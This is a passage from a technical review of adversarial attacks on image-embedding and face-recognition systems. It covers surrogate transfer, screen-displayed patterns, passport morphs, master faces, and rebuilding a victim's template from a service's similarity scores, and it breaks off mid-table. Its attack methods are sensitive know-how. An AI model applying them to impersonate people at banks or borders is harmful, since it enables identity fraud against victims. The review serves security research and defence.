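For a ranked search, the objective can target the order of the results directly. Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, study systems that work out where a camera is by finding the most similar photograph of a known place. Their attack raises the score

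$$m+\min_{p}\|f(x')-p\|-\min_{n}\|f(x')-n\|$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture, $p$ runs over the references for the correct place, $n$ runs over the five wrong references nearest to the original picture, and $m$ is a margin of 0.1. Once the score exceeds $m$, some wrong reference is closer than every correct one.

This is almost the triplet loss, except that Kira and colleagues do not turn negative values into zero. If the nearest correct reference is at a distance of 0.45 and the nearest wrong one is at 1.26, the score is −0.71. A triplet loss would replace that with zero, and its gradient would also be zero. An attacker who used the training loss unchanged would therefore make no progress on the inputs that match best, and might conclude that the model resists attack.

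### Results on birds, cars and products

Panum and colleagues measured how vulnerable embeddings are to small changes to the input after ordinary training. They trained standard networks on three public collections: photographs of 200 bird species, 196 car models and about 22,600 products from eBay listings. They used half of the categories in each collection for training and the other half for testing, so the test categories were new to the network, as a newly enrolled customer would be. Each embedding had 128 numbers, and a picture counted as correct if its nearest neighbour belonged to the same category.

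The attack pushed each picture away from its nearest neighbour of the same category, using five steps of 0.004 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

| Collection | Training loss | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Contrastive | 59.1% | 3.9% |
| Birds | Triplet | 59.3% | 4.0% |
| Cars | Contrastive | 74.0% | 1.4% |
| Cars | Triplet | 74.0% | 0.7% |
| Products | Contrastive | 71.8% | 0.7% |
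| Products | Triplet | 69.6% | 0.2% |

The two losses gave much the same result, so neither protects a model by itself. The test used the nearest-neighbour rule, which has no threshold, so the attack succeeded if any wrong neighbour became the nearest. The results are therefore better evidence of how attacks evade a search than of how they impersonate a chosen person.

Panum and colleagues also ran the attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 4, and accuracy stayed higher, between 1.2 and 9.6 percent. Their images had 150,528 values, so changing each by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 3.9. If both budgets use the same scale, the second attack could have produced any perturbation available to the first, yet it did less damage. Five steps were evidently too few to find the best $\ell_2$ perturbation. The accuracy measured after an attack is therefore an upper limit on the accuracy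 that would remain after a better one.

### Current embedding models

Those 2021 experiments used networks that are now old. Many image-search systems today start from a large general-purpose model such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. The newer models match ordinary inputs far better, but those not trained to resist attacks still fail under small perturbations.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tested whether embeddings could prove that one picture is a copy of another. They compared a range of models on pairs containing an image and a heavily edited copy of it, and on pairs of unrelated images. They measured the probability that a copy pair gets a higher similarity score than an unrelated pair, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses. SSCD, a model built for detecting copies,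 reached 0.986. They then ran a 20-step attack with a budget of 4/255 that pushed copies apart and pulled unrelated images together. This lowered the figure to 0.057, meaning that the attacked model almost always rated unrelated images as more alike than copies.

DINOv2, the most accurate model in the test at 0.990, resisted the attack noticeably better. Across all the models, Fairoze and colleagues found a weak link between accuracy and resistance, and they suggest that better models might become more resistant without special effort. They also warn that an attack designed for a specific model would probably do more damage than their fixed one.

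Later results give little support to that hope. Belousov and colleagues attacked a small version of DINOv2 with 50 steps and a budget of 3/255. Its score for finding pictures of the same Oxford landmark fell from 84.46 to 0.46 out of 100. This doesn't contradict the earlier ranking of models, because the tasks and versions differ, but a model can rank above other models and still fail almost completely under attack.

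Kira and colleagues used the lowest budget, 1/255, which is less than half of what Panum and colleagues used. They tested SuperVLAD and BoQ, two current place-recognition models that both build on a larger DINOv2. On four benchmarks, the models' first result was correct for between 68.9 and 93.7 percent of pictures before the attack, and for at most 0.2 percent after 20 steps of it. We can't infer that the newer models are weaker, because the attack took four times as many steps as Panum and colleagues' attack and the tasks are different. But five years of improvements to embeddings have not also made them resistant to attack.

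Face recognition models are also vulnerable to semantic attacks, which alter the look of a face instead of adding faint noise. *StyleAT* (2026) tests seven models against these attacks. In one test, an ArcFace model's accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 45.0 percent as the attack budget grew.

All of these attackers had the models' weights and control over exact pixel values, and the basic attack depends on that control. When Belousov and colleagues flipped the attacked landmark pictures left to right before computing the embeddings, the score recovered from 0.46 to 82.02. Blurring them restored it to 81.63. The basic attack fits its perturbation to one arrangement of pixels, so it loses its effect when that arrangement changes.

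An attacker can allow for this by averaging gradients over many randomly resized, rotated and flipped copies of the image. Belousov and colleagues also ran an attack of this kind, and flipping then restored the score to only 4.02. Blurring still restored it to about 75, but the attack had not accounted for blur, so an attacker who expected it might do better.

### Why attacks transfer

Some services distribute their model's weights to users. Fairoze and colleagues note that in 2021 Apple put NeuralHash, an embedding model for recognising known images of child abuse, on users' devices. Attacks that forced different images to match appeared soon after. If the weights are private, an attacker can use a surrogate model instead.

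A surrogate can help an attacker even though two networks that start training from different random weights will give the same face unrelated lists of 512 numbers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that if two networks compute the same output from every input, a change to the input has the same effect on both, however different their internal numbers are. The same guarantee does not hold for a change made directly to the networks' internal numbers.

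The argument carries over to similarity scores. Suppose the target's embeddings are the surrogate's embeddings after a rotation $Q$ of the whole space. A rotation preserves angles, so

$$\big(Qf(x)\big)\cdot\big(Qf(y)\big)=f(x)\cdot f(y)$$

The surrogate and the target give every pair of pictures the same cosine. The gradients of that cosine with respect to the pixels are therefore identical, and an attack prepared on the surrogate works equally well on the target.

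For this to work, the attacker has to compute both embeddings on the surrogate, which requires a photograph of the victim. A copy of the victim's template from the target's database would not work instead, because it would point in an unrelated direction in the surrogate's space. By a formula in Gupta and colleagues' analysis, the cosine between a vector of 512 numbers and a randomly rotated copy of it has an average absolute value of only about 0.035.

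Developers train real models on similar pictures, often from the same public collections, with similar losses and for the same purpose. The models therefore assign similar scores to similar pairs, even though they are not exact rotations of each other. To the extent that the same pixel changes also raise or lower their scores, the models are vulnerable to changes in the same directions.

In the worked example, suppose the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's for 75 percent of the 37,632 input values, and all the gradients are of equal size. The values with the wrong sign cancel a third of the gain from the rest, so the cosine rises by 0.19 instead of 0.38. The stranger reaches 0.39, short of the 0.5 threshold. Reaching it would require the correct sign for about 90 percent of the values. An attack that easily passes the threshold on the surrogate can therefore fail on the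 target even when their gradients have the same sign for most values, and a stricter threshold makes failure more likely.

### What limits transfer

Gupta and colleagues tested their explanation on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. They computed a single perturbation intended to change the classification of 20 pictures from one category to another. It worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers they had not attacked. When they perturbed the classifiers' internal numbers instead, the attack succeeded on the original classifiers but mostly failed on the others. They allowed pixel changes far larger than 0.01 and used very similar classifiers, so these conditions are close to the best case for an attacker.

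An attack loses much more of its effect on face models of different designs. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025), a baseline attack prepared on MobileFace, a compact face model, succeeded against that model in 99 to 100 percent of attempts. Against three other face models, evasion succeeded in 31 to 44 percent of attempts and impersonation in 38 to 70 percent. An attacker who can submit several different pictures may still need only one of them to work.

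Architecture seems to explain much of the difference. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) tests a standard attack on image classifiers, prepared on several surrogates at once. The attack succeeded 78 to 79 percent of the time against two convolutional networks, an older type that scans an image with small filters, and 30 to 34 percent of the time against two vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and compare them with one another.

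An attack's success also depends on the target's training. Some developers train models on adversarial examples to make them resistant, and these models respond to different pixel changes from ordinary ones. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports an attack on a resistant classifier that succeeded 0.53 percent of the time with an ordinary surrogate and 8.16 percent with a resistant one. Against an ordinary target, using resistant surrogates lowered the success rate by an average of 35 percentage points. An attacker who doesn't know how the operator trained the target can easily choose the wrong kind of surrogate.

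To avoid relying on a single surrogate, attackers can prepare one perturbation against several. Bai and colleagues do this for embeddings by averaging the distances that the models compute. They can't average the embeddings themselves because one model may produce 512 numbers and another 2,048. Earlier research on classifiers had found that using several surrogates helps a great deal, but Gupta and colleagues saw no benefit from adding more, possibly because theirs differed only in their starting weights and were too similar to add much.

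They also found that a larger budget made the attack stronger on the surrogate but did not improve transfer. But under the linear estimate, tripling the budget should triple the gain on both models. One explanation is that the additional change fits details specific to the surrogate. If so, an attacker can't tell from success on their own model how well the attack will work against a service, and has to test it there.

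## Face verification under attack

An attacker who has raised a similarity score on a surrogate model still has to raise it on a working service. The altered image has to get through the steps before the embedding network, and its score then has to reach the operator's threshold.

### The steps of a verification

A thief who has a photograph of a bank's customer might use it to try to get into the customer's account. The bank's app first takes a picture with the phone's camera or, in an injection attack, receives a file that the thief has substituted for the camera's output. A liveness check then looks for signs that a real person is in front of the camera. The matcher checks whether the face is the customer's, so an image that fools one check may not fool the other.

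Next, a detector has to find a face in the picture. Kilany and Mahfouz name MTCNN and RetinaFace, both neural networks, as leading detectors. If the detector finds nothing, the matcher has nothing to compare. Nazari and colleagues therefore required that MTCNN find a face in each of their attack images.

The system then aligns the face. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, this step raised FaceNet's accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild from 98.87 to 99.63 percent, which removed about two-thirds of its errors. Alignment recalculates each pixel from its neighbours, so a faint pattern prepared for the original photograph reaches the network slightly blurred. An attacker can reduce this blurring by preparing the pattern on the aligned crop and mapping it back onto the full photograph.

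The network turns the cropped face into an embedding, and the system computes its similarity to the customer's template. AWS's *Rekognition face matching* describes the same sequence for Amazon's cloud service, as released in October 2024. Rekognition returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The company using it decides whether the faces match by comparing the score with a threshold, having an employee look at the pictures, or both, so two companies can get very different security from the same model.

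The camera also affects the choice of threshold. AWS contrasts a phone app, whose selfies are sharp and well lit, with a doorway camera that takes darker, blurrier pictures. Genuine users would tend to score lower on the doorway camera, so its operator would have to lower the threshold or reject more of them.

### What a match opens

On a phone, a match can unlock the device, approve payments and open private files, but the attacker must be holding the phone. When a bank opens accounts remotely, an attacker whose selfie matches the portrait on the victim's identity document can open an account in the victim's name. According to AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, Aella Credit, a West African financial company, can use Rekognition to verify customers without human intervention. At an automated border gate, a match with the passport photograph lets the traveller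 cross under the identity in the passport.

Evasion helps an attacker when a match would expose them. For example, when an agency checks whether an applicant already holds a driving licence under another name, one who avoids a match can get a second identity. At a login, evasion only locks out the account's owner, so a thief gains nothing from it.

A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion easier. In the two-dimensional example, with a limit of 60°, the customer's selfie at 26° from the template has to move 34° to avoid matching, and a stranger's at 78° has to move 18° to match. If the operator tightened the limit to 50°, the customer's selfie would have to move only 24° and the stranger's 28°. An agency looking for duplicate licences therefore has a reason to set a looser threshold than a bank, and to have staff check the extra false matches.

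### Thresholds in use

The one-to-one test in NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) fixes the FMR, by default at one in a million, and measures the FNMR at that setting. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, the March 2026 update included more than 350 algorithms. Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th on photographs taken at borders, with an FNMR of 0.0108, which means it rejected about one genuine pair in 93.

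The leaders refused fewer, although the article does not give their rates. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* puts the best FNMRs of August 2020 between 0.0025 and 0.0035, which means that the best algorithms accepted more than 99.6 percent of genuine pairs. The FMR was set at one in a million for visa photographs and one in 100,000 for police mugshots. The 2026 ranking used different photographs, so comparing the figures would not measure progress.

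The requirement for real logins is looser. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's rules for people who log in to US government services online. The FMR must be at most one in 10,000 in every demographic group, with groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. The system must also use one fixed threshold for everyone, so the group with the most false matches determines how strict it has to be. The FNMR should be below 5 percent.

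The European agency Frontex recommends a false match rate (FMR) of at most one in 1,000 for border checks, according to Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*.

Amazon gives its recommendations as similarity scores, which are harder to interpret. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition to search 25,000 arrest photographs for the faces of all 535 members of Congress, and got 28 incorrect matches. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* reproduces part of the reply in which Amazon called the default threshold of 80 wrong for public safety and recommended 99. According to BuzzFeed News' *We Tested the FBI's Most Wanted List on Amazon's Celebrity*, Amazon had suggested 95 a day earlier. *About-Face*, by the US watchdog group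 POGO, cites a blog post Amazon wrote with a police client that featured a threshold of 85.

That test involved about 13.4 million comparisons. If each incorrect result came from one false match, the false match rate was about two in a million, which would be excellent for a login. Yet 5 percent of the searches returned the wrong person, because each search compared a face with 25,000 others.

AWS still recommends a threshold of 99 where accuracy is important, and gives police work as an example in which staff should review the results. It also suggests 99, without human review, for checking an employee's face alongside a badge, and mentions 95 as a possible threshold for identity verification. AWS has since placed a moratorium on police use of its face comparison in criminal investigations.

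Similarity scores have no common scale, so a threshold of 99 does not mean that one match in 100 is wrong. AWS publishes Rekognition's error rates for one setting, a threshold of 95. The testing laboratory iBeta measured them on sharp, well-lit photographs of six groups defined by skin tone and gender. The highest FMR in any group was about 1.2 in a million, and the highest FNMR was about 2.8 in 10,000. Darker or blurrier photographs would give different rates at the same threshold.

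### What the false match rate leaves out

These FMRs cover impostors who make no effort to match. Temoshok and colleagues set the one-in-10,000 requirement for such "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own biometric. They give the FMR's omission of active impersonation as one reason why a face isn't enough on its own. Under their rules, a face counts only together with a physical device that the user has, and the system must check for presentation attacks.

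The FMR measures how many natural faces fall inside the region around a template, while an attacker's success depends on how far their own embedding must move to reach that region and how easily changes to the input can move it.

Tightening the limit in the two-dimensional example from 60° to 50° raises the cosine threshold from 0.5 to 0.64. In a real system, a change of that size could reduce the FMR by a large factor, because few strangers would score that high. By the earlier linear estimate, the stranger at 78° would need a perturbation budget of about 0.012 instead of 0.008, or roughly three of the 255 brightness steps instead of two. This increase would make little difference to an attacker with the model's weights, but the stricter threshold would stop more transfer attacks.

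Repeated attempts also help an attacker more than an ordinary stranger. Ten selfies of one stranger have similar embeddings, so if the first fails, the other nine will probably fail too. But an attacker can submit ten different perturbations. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 40 percent of the time. Temoshok and colleagues allow a face system with an adequate presentation attack check up to ten consecutive failures before it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds for each further attempt. After 100 failures, it must turn off face login for that user.

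### Impersonation with generated images

In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works by removing noise, to make one person's photograph match another person. They report an average success rate of 85.9 percent against models that the attack had not used.

For each pair of people, the attack trains a small set of weights added to the generator and leaves the rest unchanged. In each of 65 iterations, the generator reconstructs the attacker's aligned face from a noisy version, a mask limits the changes mostly to the face, and three surrogate models compare the result with the victim's photograph. The training loss falls as the new embedding gets closer to the victim's and further from the attacker's. One picture takes about 88 seconds on a data-centre processor.

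The attack then has to reverse the alignment and blend the new face into the original photograph. Ahmadieh and Karimian avoided a form of blending that preserves the fine texture of the original, because it would have brought back the attacker's features and undone the attack. They measured success after blending, so the results include its effects.

The test used 1,000 photographs from each of two public collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ. Five people from each collection served as victims, and each was the target of 200 photographs. The attack used three of four face models as surrogates, and the result was tested on the fourth. Each model's threshold was set at a false match rate of one in 100.

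| Model attacked | Unaltered photographs that matched the victim (FFHQ / CelebA-HQ) | Altered photographs that matched the victim (FFHQ / CelebA-HQ) |
|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 3.2% / 2.1% | 88.8% / 90.6% |
| IRSE50 | 2.2% / 5.6% | 94.6% / 94.8% |
| MobileFace | 4.9% / 13.6% | 95.4% / 96.2% |
| FaceNet | 2.1% / 0.8% | 63.4% / 63.4% |

The transfer is impressive, but the threshold is lenient. Its FMR of one in 100 is 100 times the maximum that NIST allows for government logins and 10,000 times the default in NIST's algorithm test. The threshold was even more lenient on these photographs, where an average of 4.3 percent of the unaltered ones matched instead of the expected 1 percent or so. With only five victims in each collection, one person who resembles many others could account for much of the difference.

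The success rate at an FMR of one in 10,000 would be lower, but we can't calculate it from these results. One part of the training loss stops rewarding further similarity once the score is slightly above the threshold, so some successful pictures may have passed only narrowly. But an attacker who expected a stricter threshold could set a higher target during training.

Ahmadieh and Karimian also submitted 100 pairs from each collection to Face++, a commercial face comparison service, and plotted the confidence scores it returned. This shows that outsiders can test such pictures on a real matcher. Turning the scores into a success rate would require a threshold, and the test did not include the liveness check that a bank might add.

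Older attacks succeeded less often at the same threshold. In Ahmadieh and Karimian's comparison, a 2019 method that adds noise to the image succeeded 41.4 percent of the time on average, and a 2024 noise-based method succeeded 69.6 percent. However, the diffusion attack changes the image much more. Its average image quality score corresponds to a typical change of about ten of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel value, even though much of the background stays the same.

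As training proceeds, the attack alters the jawline, eyes and skin texture to resemble the victim's, so it is partly an adversarial perturbation and partly a face swap. To the extent that the new face really looks like the victim, a high similarity score is what the network's developers intended, and training the network to ignore faint noise would not prevent it.

### Glasses, screens and projected light

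A physical attacker can't change each pixel by an exact amount, so they put a strong pattern on something in the camera's view. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues introduced adversarial eyeglasses, which Ahmadieh and Karimian describe as pioneering. The frames cover only a small area near the eyes, but the attacker can choose any colours for it. The pattern has to keep working as the head turns and the light changes.

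Such attacks exploit the tolerance that face models need to recognise someone with new glasses, different makeup or longer hair. AWS points out that a matcher can't be highly sensitive to small differences between people, such as those between identical twins, and also insensitive to changes such as makeup that emphasises the cheekbones. It adds that two people who differ only in the shape of their eyes might look the same in identical sunglasses.

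An attacker can also project a pattern of light onto their face. They then don't need to print or wear anything, and they can change the pattern between attempts. But bright ambient light would weaken the pattern, and it would shift across the face whenever the attacker moved.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed adversarial patterns on a phone screen instead of printing them. Volunteers held the phone near their mouths in front of a commercial face recognition camera. In this evasion attack, the camera should still detect a face but fail to recognise the authorised user. The researchers had no access to the camera's model, so they computed each pattern on three surrogate models, ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, by lowering the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the volunteer's picture with and without the pattern.

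The surrogates take crops of only 112 by 112 pixels, too coarse for a phone screen. Leonenkova and colleagues therefore optimised a larger pattern and shrank it by taking the median of neighbouring pixels before passing it to each surrogate. They tried one version of the attack that encourages smooth patterns and one that does not.

Five volunteers each tried five patterns per method, five times each, giving 125 trials per method. The smooth version succeeded in 56 percent of trials and the other version in 48 percent, compared with 24 to 28 percent for three earlier attacks. The two new versions differ by only ten trials, which is too few to rank them with five volunteers, but this result does not support the claim that patterns shown on a screen work better without smoothing.

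According to Leonenkova and colleagues, the camera still detects the person correctly when the screen is black, white or shows a random pattern. If so, the effect comes from the computed pattern and not just from covering the mouth. They did not test proprietary defences or state the camera's threshold, which matters because a strict threshold makes evasion easier. The same patterns had less effect on Face++. The new attacks lowered its similarity score to between 0.755 and 0.777, compared with 0.784 to 0.804 for the earlier ones.

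At a locked door, this attack only keeps the attacker out. It would be more useful against a camera that compares faces with a watchlist, if nobody nearby noticed the phone. Impersonation with such a pattern would be harder, because the embedding would have to stay close to one template while the attacker's pose and the lighting varied.

### Morphs

The blended portraits in the Hong Kong and Amsterdam frauds were morphs. If a passport photo is a morph, both of the people blended in it may be able to use the passport. The attack happens at enrolment, and the matcher at the border later works as intended, because the reference photo resembles both people.

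Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the two people, both of length one, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. The point halfway between them, scaled to length one, is

$$m=\frac{a+b}{\|a+b\|}$$

Its cosine with each person is

$$m\cdot a=m\cdot b=\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

If two people's embeddings are at right angles, $c$ is 0 and the midpoint has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If the two people look somewhat alike and $c$ is 0.2, the cosine rises to 0.77. A criminal can therefore improve the odds by choosing an accomplice with a similar face.

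These figures are upper limits, because no embedding can have a higher cosine with both people at once than the midpoint does. The embedding of a blended photograph may lie elsewhere. If its projection onto the plane of $a$ and $b$ points to the midpoint but has a length of only 0.8, its cosine with each person falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

The live picture at the border also differs from the earlier one. If its embedding has a cosine of 0.9 with the traveller's original embedding, and the remaining difference is unrelated to the morph, the score falls again, to 0.51. The morph would still barely pass at a threshold of 0.5, but poor lighting could cause either person to be refused.

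The blend can be unequal. With two people at right angles and a limit of 60°, any point on the arc between them that is 30° to 60° from the first person matches both, so the photograph can look more like the passport applicant than like the accomplice. At 40° from the applicant, its cosine is 0.77 with the applicant and 0.64 with the accomplice. Such a photograph is more convincing to the official who receives the application, but it leaves the accomplice less room for variation at the border.

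Lowering the false match rate (FMR) does not necessarily stop a morph. Even if a model placed the embeddings of any two strangers at right angles, a morph whose embedding lay midway between them would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. To reject that morph by score alone, the operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, which would also refuse genuine travellers whose two pictures differed enough to score below the threshold.

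### Master faces

The same geometry applies to morphs of more than two people. If the embeddings of $k$ people are all at right angles to each other, the point in the middle has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each. That is 0.58 for three people and 0.5 for four. At a threshold of 0.5, no picture can match more than four such people, because the squares of its cosines with them can't add up to more than 1.

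In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021) generated pictures of faces and tested them against one photograph of each of 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild. In some cases, a single picture matched more than 20 percent of the people, and nine pictures together matched between 40 and 60 percent. An attacker who knew nothing about a particular victim could try the nine pictures in turn, like a list of common passwords.

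A master face could not match many people if their embeddings were all at right angles to one another. If many people each have a cosine of at least $t$ with one picture, the average cosine between those people must be at least about $t^2$, or 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5. The people need not match one another, but the model must place them on the same side of the sphere, with the master face near the middle of the group.

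Shmelkin and colleagues tested three models: FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. They set the threshold at an FMR of about one in 1,000 for the first two and used the recommended threshold for Dlib. They also grouped the Dlib embeddings into nine clusters. The cluster centres matched 91.63 percent of the people, so even greater coverage was possible in the embedding space than the pictures achieved.

But an attacker has to submit a picture, and a point in embedding space may not correspond to a realistic face. When Shmelkin and colleagues trained a network to turn the nine centres into images, Dlib's detector found a face in only two of the images. The best of the nine matched about 2 percent of the people.

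So they searched among realistic faces instead. StyleGAN, a face generator, turns a list of 512 numbers into a portrait. The search generates a batch of 22 portraits, counts how many people each one matches, and uses the most successful to choose the next batch. A small network predicts which candidates are worth testing. After finding one master face, the search removes the people it matches and looks for another that matches as many of the rest as possible. This needs no gradients from the face model, but it requires a great many comparisons.

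The figure of 40 to 60 percent came from searching and testing on the same people. Terhörst and colleagues report that when Shmelkin and colleagues searched on one group and tested on another, coverage was 17 to 22 percent. An ordinary stranger would match about 0.1 percent at the same nominal threshold.

Terhörst and colleagues then tested the published master faces, along with similar pictures from another research group, on six newer models, including ArcFace and MagFace. They used three larger collections, with up to 26,000 photographs. At an FMR of one in 1,000, the pictures matched between 0.01 and 0.31 percent of people. The pictures' similarity scores closely resembled those between ordinary strangers.

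Even the figure of 0.31 percent does not suggest an effect, because Terhörst and colleagues counted a person as matched if any of their photographs matched, so each picture had several chances to match a person with several photographs. At a very lenient FMR of one in ten, the other group's pictures matched between 2.96 and 8.94 percent of photographs, which is less than the 10 percent expected for ordinary strangers.

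The two sets of results are compatible because the first study searched for master faces and tested them on the same model, while Terhörst and colleagues tested those faces on models not used in the search. They found that the faces transfer badly, but they did not search for new master faces on the newer models.

Terhörst and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect fewer master faces. They calculated what share of people the best possible master face could match if a model separated everyone perfectly. With a distance limit of 0.4, the share was 12.5 percent in two dimensions and 7.5 percent in three. With each added dimension, the number of people who fit on the embedding sphere grows much faster than the number who fit around one master face, so the share should become tiny in the hundreds of dimensions that real models use. The exact share is uncertain because they calculated results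 only for up to ten dimensions and extrapolated beyond that. Real models also don't separate everyone perfectly. The earlier master faces mainly showed very old or very young people, which suggests that the models separated those groups poorly.

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extends the original work by generating master faces for more recent models and testing them on a more racially diverse collection. It also reports high impersonation rates for master faces that match a 2D and a 3D face model at the same time. Newer models can therefore still have master faces, although an attacker would have to search for them on the target model or a close copy of it.

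Temoshok and colleagues allow ten consecutive failures before a delay, so an attacker could try nine pictures without being delayed. But their rules also require the user's physical device, so the attacker would have to steal a new device for each account, and a master face would lose much of its advantage over a photograph of the victim.

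## What similarity scores and stored templates reveal

An attacker can build a master face without any information about a particular victim. A service that returns similarity scores provides such information, because each score limits where the victim's template can lie. With enough scores, an attacker can estimate the template without seeing the victim's face, then generate a picture that matches it. An attacker who steals the template can generate the picture without estimating the template first.

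### A score is an equation

When embeddings have length one, the similarity score is the inner product of the probe's embedding and the template, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. The attacker chose the probe and can compute its embedding, so each score gives one linear equation whose only unknowns are the template's coordinates.

Suppose embeddings have three dimensions and the victim's template is (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), which the attacker doesn't know. The attacker submits three faces whose embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, −0.6, 0.8). At a threshold of 0.5 the service refuses all three, but it returns their scores: 0.48, 0.224 and 0.096. If the unknown template is $(a, b, c)$, then

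$$a=0.48,\qquad -0.6a+0.8b=0.224,\qquad -0.6b+0.8c=0.096$$

The first equation gives $a$, the second then gives $b = 0.64$, and the third gives $c = 0.6$. Geometrically, the scores from the three refused attempts narrow the template first to a circle on the sphere, then to two points on that circle, and finally to a single point.

The attacker could have stopped after two scores, which are enough to find $a$ and $b$. Setting $c$ to zero and scaling the result to length one gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose cosine with the true template is 0.8, well above the threshold.

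In 512 dimensions, an exact solution generally takes 512 independent scores. A hundred scores fix the template's position along 100 directions and say nothing about the other 412. If the probes' embeddings $x_i$ are at right angles to each other and their scores are $s_i$, the estimate $\hat y$ and its cosine with the true template $y$ are

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{100}s_i x_i,\qquad \cos(\hat y,y)=\|\hat y\|=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{100}s_i^2}$$

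The estimate is more accurate when more of the template lies in the span of the 100 directions. If the template pointed in a random direction, about 20 percent of its squared length would lie in that span, and the cosine between the estimate and the template would be about 0.44.

Whether a picture's similarity score is high enough to pass depends on the threshold. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) estimated thresholds for four open-source face models. They were between 0.19 and 0.26 at a false match rate of one in 1,000, and between 0.52 and 0.55 at one in a million. A picture with a cosine similarity of 0.44 would pass at the first setting and fail at the second.

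### Separately trained models share a geometry

So far the attacker has computed the probes' embeddings with the service's own model. If the attacker uses a surrogate model instead, the same equations work as long as the two models give every pair of faces nearly the same cosine, because the service's scores are then approximately the inner products of the surrogate's embeddings. The solution is the embedding that the surrogate would have computed from the victim's photograph.

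McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, tested how similar the geometries of real models are. They looked for a fixed rotation that would turn one model's embeddings into another's, using ten face models that differed in training data, architecture or loss. When each model compared its own embeddings, it accepted an average of 96 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of one in 100. When the researchers compared embeddings from two models after rotating one to match the other, the average was 91 percent. Using a general linear map, which can also stretch and shear the space, raised the average to 95 percent.

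A few hundred faces processed by both models were often enough to find the rotation, though some pairs of models needed more. An attacker who has both models' embeddings of enough faces can therefore rotate a stolen template into the surrogate's space, where it would otherwise point in an unrelated direction. In a US defence research programme, McNeely-White and colleagues similarly linked embeddings from two participants' models without access to either model or to the faces.

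*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) confirmed the finding with newer models. The researchers searched one model's gallery with another model's embeddings. Without alignment, the top result was the right person about 2 percent of the time. When they aligned the embeddings with a linear map, it was right 97 percent of the time for models trained on faces and 71 percent for general-purpose image models. They fitted the map without data from anyone in the test.

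The agreement is weaker at strict thresholds. For most pairs of general-purpose models, fewer than 15 percent of genuine pairs matched at a false match rate of one in 1,000. A map can be accurate enough to rank the right person first but still leave the two embeddings too far apart to pass a threshold.

The two papers explain the shared geometry differently. McNeely-White and colleagues attribute it mainly to the task, because their models all learned to tell faces apart but differed in most other respects. Rubab and colleagues also found it in models never trained for face recognition. They suggest that it comes from the faces themselves, which vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, expression and lighting, and that different models capture this same structure in different coordinates.

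### Why a hundred queries used to fall short

Older score-based attacks refined an image by trial and error, using 4,000 to 50,000 queries per face. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) reduced this to 100 by solving for the template. They could choose all the query faces in advance, and the embeddings of these faces were nearly at right angles to one another. On photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the attack matched 13.9 percent of targets on Amazon's Rekognition at a threshold of 90. A later reproduction matched 0.33 percent at 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for police work.

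Kim, Paik and colleagues traced the shortfall to three errors:

- The service and the surrogate do not have exactly the same geometry. The attacker also has to convert Rekognition's scores into estimated cosines.
- A hundred scores leave most directions of the template unknown.
- The attacker must submit a picture, and the network that turns an estimated embedding into a face does not reproduce that embedding perfectly.

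The researchers measured the errors by running the 2024 attack on open-source models and removing the errors in turn. With all three present, the rebuilt faces had an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with their targets, and about 0.2 percent passed the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. Attacking the surrogate, which removes the mismatch between models, raised the average to 0.46. Using the estimated embedding without turning it into a picture raised it to 0.53.

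Finally, they used principal component analysis to choose the 100 directions along which face embeddings vary most. The average rose to 0.64, and more than 97 percent passed. Face embeddings are not spread evenly through the embedding space, so directions chosen this way capture more of a template than random ones.

### Results at strict thresholds

A real attacker can reduce these errors but not remove them. Kim and colleagues kept the better directions, built a more accurate face-generating network, and corrected for the mismatch using the service's similarity scores for pairs of query faces. They then repeated the attack on Rekognition with 100 queries per target. The table gives the share of 3,000 LFW targets that the rebuilt faces matched.

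| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, reproduced | 21.13% | 9.27% | 0.33% |
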